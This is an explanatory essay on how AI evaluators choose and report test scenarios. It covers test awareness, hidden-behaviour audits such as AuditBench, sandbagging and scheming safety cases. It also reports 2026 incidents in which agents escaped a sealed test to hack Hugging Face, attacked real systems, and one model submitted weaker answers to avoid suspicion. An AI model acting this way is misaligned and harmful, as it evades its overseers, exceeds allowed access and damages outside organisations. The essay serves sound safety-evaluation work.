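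Anthropic answers that Mythos Preview probably couldn't plan such a well-judged performance without visible reasoning. This partly assumes the conclusion, because it relies on the model being bad at opaque reasoning. The maths experiments provide some independent support, since a model has little obvious reason to underperform on them. But Anthropic also describes a transcript in which Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers to a research task and submitted a weaker one to look less suspicious. This shows that the model can reason about how its scores will look, though one transcript doesn't establish a habit.

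Claude's concern about the August assessment is that training may have improved behaviour only in the tests, a problem known as *overfitting*. To avoid this, Anthropic keeps its audits and monitoring separate from training. When an audit or monitoring reveals a problem, researchers build a small separate test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy differs from both the small test and the audits and monitoring. Anthropic considers the remaining risk low. Thezvi is less confident and argues that overfitting can be subtler than training on the test, because developers who know what they will measure tend to optimise for it.

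Anthropic's main protection against evaluation awareness is data from its staff's use of Mythos Preview in their own projects, which it describes as inherently immune to the problem. That is true if the model behaves well only in tests. Under Hypothesis B, however, the model behaves well when it thinks someone is observing it. Anthropic monitored this work, and a model that assumed it was being monitored would have had the same reason to behave well as in a test. Evidence from real use is therefore more realistic, but it doesn't rule out B.

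Anthropic also has Claude models grade many of the tests, and these graders might overlook the faults of a closely related model. As a check that doesn't depend on Claude, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, choosing a substantial minority of them without using a model's scores. They found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering.

### METR's doubts about the assessment

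METR examined an earlier version of the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about the sensitivity, or recall, of the alignment assessment. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, so METR thought it might have missed other things too. METR also objected that much of the evidence came from artificial scenarios, without a thorough study of whether the model had recognised them as artificial and behaved differently as a result.

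Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 made four key claims, and METR agreed or mostly agreed with three. It marked itself "Uncertain" on the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. The tests of covert ability hadn't used strong methods for drawing out the model's abilities, such as extra training on the task. Anthropic had also told METR privately that its own SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems. These had probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they left METR somewhat more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

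METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model, because it only exists after the release.

The April update addresses some of these points. Researchers suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being in a test and repeated parts of the audit. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but its levels of deception and power-seeking changed little. If the suppression worked, this is evidence against the model only pretending to be honest in tests. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that was pretending, and didn't use the method in its most realistic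 tests. Anthropic also tested a version of the model that refused less often, which did slightly worse on the side tasks. It still hadn't given the model extra training in covert tasks. It argues that the obvious way to do so, training directly against a monitor, would produce unrealistically high scores.

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Incidents that Anthropic noticed only later, such as the website hacks, are evidence both about the models and that a lack of alarms is less reassuring than Anthropic had thought.

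### Measuring what an audit misses

With model organisms, evaluators don't have to assume that an audit works, because they already know which fault it should find. Anthropic reports these results:

| Deliberately flawed models | Did the audit find the fault? |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a subtle fault that researchers had worked hard to hide | Yes, with human investigators |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models with instructions to behave oddly | In 7 of 10 cases |
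| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models with subtle misalignment from realistic training | Yes, in all four |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic, but not to conceal it | Yes, in all three |
| A model that puts flaws into code only under a particular condition | No |

The missed model comes closest to hypothesis B. Its harmful behaviour depended on a condition that could plausibly arise in real work but didn't arise in the audit or in Anthropic's own use at the time. Anthropic's monitoring of real use would have caught the behaviour, and its monitoring of training detected the data that produced it. But a clean audit of this model would have given no evidence about whether it had this fault.

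Adding up the rows would give a misleading recall because the audits differed. The human investigators used only some of the methods that Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview, and the Sonnet 4.5 models had no training in concealment. The audit of the four Sonnet 4 models also found worrying behaviour, though less of it, in the ordinary comparison models. Measuring recall for hypothesis B requires many planted faults that resemble B, and the table has only one.

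Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the versions learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

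A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession.

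If the investigator's success rate were the recall for hypothesis B, a clean audit would lower a 3% weight to about 1.3% with the best tool, but only to about 2.3% for the hardest group. These figures are rough, because an audit can detect a problem without identifying the exact behaviour, and a stronger investigator with more time would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind may leave clear traces, so natural faults could be harder to find.

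One of the planted behaviours resembles hypothesis B. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. It did much better with a tool that makes the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had received the weaker training against confession. A model may sometimes indirectly reveal the condition that triggers a hidden fault, even when that condition is hard to guess.

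*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a narrower test of a more recent method, using AuditBench models. The method involves retraining a limited number of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The researchers screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The method worked on all seven.

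With only seven models, the true recall could still be as low as about 0.59. The screening was a sensible way to get a clean experiment, and the researchers registered the rules in advance, but it removed the models whose behaviour was weak or inconsistent. A type B model might behave badly too rarely to pass the same screening.

Training data offers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in scenarios. Anthropic's monitoring of training caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. But Anthropic lists sources of misalignment that would leave no visible sign in the later stages of training. A model may have learned bad behaviour from its initial training on large amounts of text, which Anthropic believes is how Claude models learned to blackmail. Individually harmless examples may also combine to teach something harmful. In the worst case, the model could deliberately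 produce harmless-looking data throughout training.

### Reading the model's internal representations

If evaluators could read a model's aims directly, it wouldn't matter whether the model recognised a test, but current tools only partly allow this. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator several tools to inspect or change the numerical patterns inside a model. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models given the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

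The tools sometimes gave useful clues. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, which the investigator discovered in only 1 of 16 runs without help. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable topics highlighted regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. In another case, the tool highlighted programming competitions, a good clue that the model cheats on impossible coding tasks, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

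Other tools produced false leads. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. Evaluators therefore need to confirm a suspicious pattern by finding the behaviour itself, which depends on choosing scenarios where it appears.

### Arguing that the model isn't capable enough

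For less capable models, evaluators could avoid the question of hidden aims by arguing that the model couldn't act on them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, worked out this approach when it looked more promising than it does now. They defined *scheming* as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and split the risk into three factors:

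P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A developer could argue that the first factor is small because the model can't scheme, or that the last is small because the model is too weak to do serious harm or safeguards would stop it. Balesni and colleagues assigned only a supporting role to evidence about the middle factor because they considered the science of alignment too immature. They also said that nobody had yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

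Anthropic has since had to rely less on the argument that its models are incapable of sabotage. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. By April 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview might be capable of every task its sabotage pathways require if it had enough computation, was not monitored and could retry after failing. The remaining argument from inability is that the model can't do these tasks both secretly and reliably.

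A limit on a model's capabilities is useful because it holds whether the model is harmless or misaligned, but it is hard to prove. METR objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on Opus 4.6's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees, which might not reliably catch a new ability. Tests can also underestimate a model that is sandbagging, and any limit has to be measured again for the next model.

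### Asking the model about itself

Evaluators can also ask a model whether it has hidden aims, which takes little effort and sometimes works. Many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models at first readily admitted their planted behaviour when asked, so they seem to have had some knowledge of it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, which made confessions much rarer but did not remove the behaviour. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents still confessed more often than those that had learned it from examples.

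Suppose that a model of type B admits its aims in 20% of interviews, and that a harmless model falsely confesses in 5%. If type B starts with a weight of 3%, a confession raises that weight to about 11%, while a denial lowers it only to about 2.5%. A confession is therefore a good reason to investigate further.

A model can also be wrong about itself without lying. In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, models called the forbidden tools unsafe and then used them under pressure. An agent of type B may never have worked unobserved, and may be no better than its evaluators at predicting what it would do. Repeating the interview doesn't help much, because a model that has learned to deny something will probably keep denying it.

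### Sorting scenarios when the weight is uncertain

The company can choose its scenarios without knowing which hypothesis is true. The evaluators can sort the list once under A and once under B, and test the unlogged scenario substantially because it is very important under B. They should test varied and more convincing versions of it, since the model may recognize any one version as a test, which limits how far repeated runs of that version can lower the weight of B.

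The company can also make the answer matter less by restoring the logging. If the weight of B stays at 2.7%, the evaluators expect B to cause about 1.6 failures a year in the 100 unlogged sessions. Restoring the logging in half of those sessions, and acting on the logs, could halve that number. To achieve the same reduction by testing, the evaluators would have to cut the chance that an agent of type B recognises the test from 90% to about 44%, and the agent would still have to pass. Restoring the logging is probably easier. An agent of type B might still wrongly believe that nobody is watching, but the company would have a record of what it did.

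## Reporting the results and revising the choice of scenarios

The evaluators know why each scenario is on their list, but the managers who decide whether to use the coding agent may see only the final report. If the report gives a single score, the managers can't tell a common, minor fault from a rare, dangerous one.

### Keeping the two kinds of result apart

Suppose the company is choosing between two versions of the agent. The evaluators have run both through the same reference scenarios and the same stress test with the replacement note:

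| | Failures in reference scenarios | Sabotage in the stress test | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Version 2 | 6% | 10% | 8% |

Version 2 is twice as good on an average that gives half its weight to a situation that arises in at most 40 of the company's 100,000 sessions a year. If Jonas's estimate of 40 is right, Version 1 will make about 2,000 ordinary mistakes a year and sabotage 12 repairs, while Version 2 will make about 6,000 ordinary mistakes and sabotage 4.

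With separate results, the managers can weigh the sabotage prevented against the ordinary mistakes added. Version 2 prevents 8 cases of sabotage but makes about 4,000 more ordinary mistakes, so it is better only if one sabotaged repair does at least 500 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. With Maria's estimate of one such session every two years, the damage would have to be 40,000 times as great. The choice therefore depends partly on how often the notices and the missing logs coincide, which the company can check.

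The report also needs a short record for each important scenario. For the retrained agent and the replacement notice, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Class | Reference scenario in its mild form, stress test in its harsh form |
| Reason | Estimates range from 0.5 to 40 sessions a year, and nobody has compared the dates of logging failures and model changes |
| Result | No sabotage in 40 versions of the harsh form, with 25 runs of each |
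| Weight | 0.3% to 3% for an agent that acts badly only when it thinks nobody is watching |
| Effect on the conclusion | Such an agent adds 0.2 to 1.8 expected failures a year in unlogged sessions |
| Not tested | Several agents working at once, or an agent that can turn off the logging itself |

If preventing at least one expected failure a year would justify paying to restore the logging, the company should restore it at any weight above about 1.7%. This threshold lies within the evaluators' range, so the managers can see that the decision is close. The last row shows the managers which uses of the agent the tests don't cover, though it is easy to leave out because the evaluators have no result to put there.

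### What developers disclose

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports the results of replaying internal coding work separately from the results of tests with automated attackers. It also discloses a change in Astra's written reasoning that makes the fall in flags harder to interpret.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) explains that these are two configurations of the same model, and that Fable 5 has extra safeguards for high-risk subjects. Readers need to know this because a stress test of Mythos 5 without filters doesn't predict what people who use Fable 5 will encounter. The card rates the alignment risk in words, and its summary originally said "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the card. Readers can find the mistake in the public list of corrections, but with a numerical estimate and a range,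 they could also have judged how much the difference mattered.

Anthropic's August risk report comes closer to stating how its conclusion could change. Anthropic lists four main limitations: models may be better at covert behaviour than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find. For each one, a decision-maker needs to know how much the rating would change if the concern proved correct.

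### Does the decision-maker understand the argument?

A manager can receive a complete report and still not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In the past, a good safety case showed that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Now a language model can produce a coherent case that no person has thought through, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time to check it.

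Barrett and colleagues therefore propose two additional documents. The first, an *Understanding Basis*, has to show that:

- the steps of the argument fit together
- the argument rests on facts and evidence
- its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision
- it agrees with outside sources, or explains why it doesn't

For the coding agent, one simplifying assumption is that the simulated repository behaves like the company's own. A reviewer would ask whether any difference between the two repositories is large enough to change the decision.

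The second document, a *Personal Understanding Statement*, is about the decision-maker, who must be able to explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the company's framing of it. The statement also records what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters.

To test the manager's ability to predict failures, a reviewer might ask what would happen if the logging failed for a month. If the agent that misbehaves when unobserved is given a weight of 3%, the expected number of failures from this source would rise from about 2 a year to about 150. A manager who expected a slight increase hasn't understood why the logging matters.

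Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an invented company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The exercise led them to change the design of the system and the decision as well as the argument. For example, they considered whether RobotCorp could take down a scheming agent in time, given the delay between detection and response, the growth of the agent's abilities, and the code already in products customers own.

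The trial shows that people can write these documents and that doing so can expose weaknesses. The researchers haven't yet given the tests of understanding to a real decision-maker, so there is no evidence that the method leads to better decisions. They also point out that companies like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers don't currently provide.

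### Looking for failures nobody listed

After release, users will put the agent in situations that no evaluator thought of. Checking predicted failure rates against real ones helps with known faults, but the company also needs a way to discover new ones. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method that OpenAI published in January 2026. It uses the way people respond to ChatGPT as a clue:

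1. A reasoning model searches past conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. Models group these diagnoses by theme, so that researchers can see which faults recur.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that automates work in a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request didn't specify whether to delete cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. The macro looked reasonable until the user ran it, so a grader that saw only ChatGPT's reply could easily have missed the problem.

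Conversations in which the mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore a useful but weak signal. Suppose the mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewers who read only those 10,000 could find at most 200 of the 1,100 conversations with violations, or 18%.

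The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without a list of faults to look for. In a separate test against human experts' labels, newer reasoning models were better than older ones at finding real problems and judging their severity. These are good signs, but they give little evidence of how many unknown faults the method misses.

For the coding agent, an engineer who undoes a repair or reopens a bug report is the equivalent of an annoyed user. But nobody would react to a hidden flaw in the update script until someone exploited it, so the company should also review a random sample of sessions in which everybody seemed satisfied.

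### The attack on Hugging Face

Three sets of incidents in 2026 tested earlier judgments about which scenarios were plausible. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal model, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their test tasks.

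In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description may be fair for customers' use, since in OpenAI's later experiments the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and software of a real product.

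But the conditions were common on OpenAI's own research systems. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI was deliberately giving some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow. The conditions also weren't independent. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An evaluator who multiplied the conditions' separate probabilities, as Maria did for the notices and missing logs, would have greatly underestimated the risk.

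OpenAI also had direct evidence weeks earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for each other in Artifactory |
| 26 May | By this date, agents have used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the message board, but the on-call team advises that the test doesn't have to stop |
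| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of Artifactory |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |

By the end of May, the possibility of an agent in a sealed test reaching the internet was no longer hypothetical. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the importance of the messages in early July.

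The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore can't establish why the warnings in May and June didn't change OpenAI's view of the risk.

### A simulation with an open connection

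After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found three incidents in its own records, involving six test runs and three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that a test with only fictional targets can appear low-risk. Anthropic also believed that the test machines had no internet connection, and Claude was told so in its instructions. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The belief that real-world harm was unlikely therefore depended on an assumption that neither company had properly checked.

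The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and continued the attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. An internal test model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Because there were so few runs, this is only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

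Here, an agent's mistaken belief that it was in a test seems to have made real attacks more likely, whereas evaluators usually worry that such a belief will make a model behave *better*. A company that uses agents for security work should therefore test what happens when an agent mistakes a real system for an exercise.

The first review was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the company's search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

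### UK AISI's runs with live internet access

UK AISI ran its test without cyber filters from 25 to 28 July. The agents didn't have to break out, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

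In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. According to the technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm. The paper leaves open how far the model realised it was dealing with real people.

Internet access was certain in this test, so only the agents' use of it had to be judged for plausibility. Their actions fell outside the intended scope, which suggests that the institute hadn't expected them as a normal result. Yet they occurred in ten runs, or 8% of the total. Nine of these runs involved Mythos 5, and five models took no such actions. If each model had about 17 runs, Mythos 5 took such actions in about half of its runs.

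UK AISI's runs started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests. Anthropic didn't publish its findings until 30 July, but OpenAI's disclosure alone was a good reason to reconsider how an agent without filters might use an open connection.

### Anthropic's change of rating

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August and attributed its greater uncertainty to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Raising a rating when uncertainty grows makes sense, but a one-word rating can't show whether the best estimate has moved or only the uncertainty around it. If Anthropic had instead changed a numerical range from 0.1–1 to 0.1–5, readers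 would have seen that only the upper end had moved.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised a second rating, for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after it discovered a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. As with the open internet connection, a safeguard that Anthropic had relied on wasn't fully in place.

Later reviews questioned Anthropic's reasoning more than its ratings. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR as criticising the method but agreeing that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold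 for automated research. Decision-makers need both findings because they may need to prepare for a higher risk while the current one is still low.

### When to reclassify a scenario

The incidents suggest four events that should make evaluators move a scenario from stress test to reference scenario, or at least estimate its frequency again:

| Event | Example from 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The situation occurs, even without harm | OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May | Treat it as a reference scenario until the records show how rare it is |
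| An assumption behind the classification turns out to be false or unchecked | Anthropic's test machines were online | Review every scenario that relied on the assumption |
| Agents get new abilities, more time or a shared service | Agents used Artifactory to exchange messages | Estimate the frequency again before the next run |
| Another organisation reports an incident under similar conditions | OpenAI disclosed its incident four days before UK AISI's test | Reclassify provisionally within days |

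One occurrence may be enough evidence for a change, because it often means that there have been others. If the company can identify only one in eight of the relevant sessions from its records, a single sighting suggests about eight real ones, which is close to the company's cut-off of 10 a year for reference scenarios.

Moving a scenario back to the stress-test category should take longer. With complete records, the company would need about 3.6 months without an occurrence to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10 a year. If it can recognise only one in eight occurrences, it would need about 2.4 years. The company can do it sooner if it removes the cause, for example by making it impossible to change models while the logging is off. Even then, the scenario should stay on the list as a stress test, because the damage would be just as great if the safeguard failed.

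After an incident, evaluators should reclassify the broader situation rather than the exact sequence of events, and then test several versions of it. Otherwise, because every incident looks predictable afterwards, following these rules could fill their list with freak events. Nobody could have been expected to predict the exact chain of flaws that led to Hugging Face, but OpenAI had seen examples since May of the broader situation, in which an agent without safeguards looks for a way out when its task seems impossible.

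Somebody also needs the authority to act on a warning. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The same alert should also go to the people who maintain the list of scenarios. If OpenAI had done this on 27 June, the evaluators could have reconsidered the risk before the tests resumed on 7 July.

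Classifications also become outdated when nobody notices a trigger, so each one needs a date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents inside four AI companies, states that its assessment ended on 16 March, so readers can tell that it doesn't cover the notes OpenAI's agents began leaving each other eight weeks later.

When evaluators change a classification, they should keep the old one and explain the difference. For example, when Anthropic revised its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions with an appendix on what had changed. The company could do the same for the replacement notice, so that next year's evaluators can see whether Maria or Jonas was right and what evidence settled the question.
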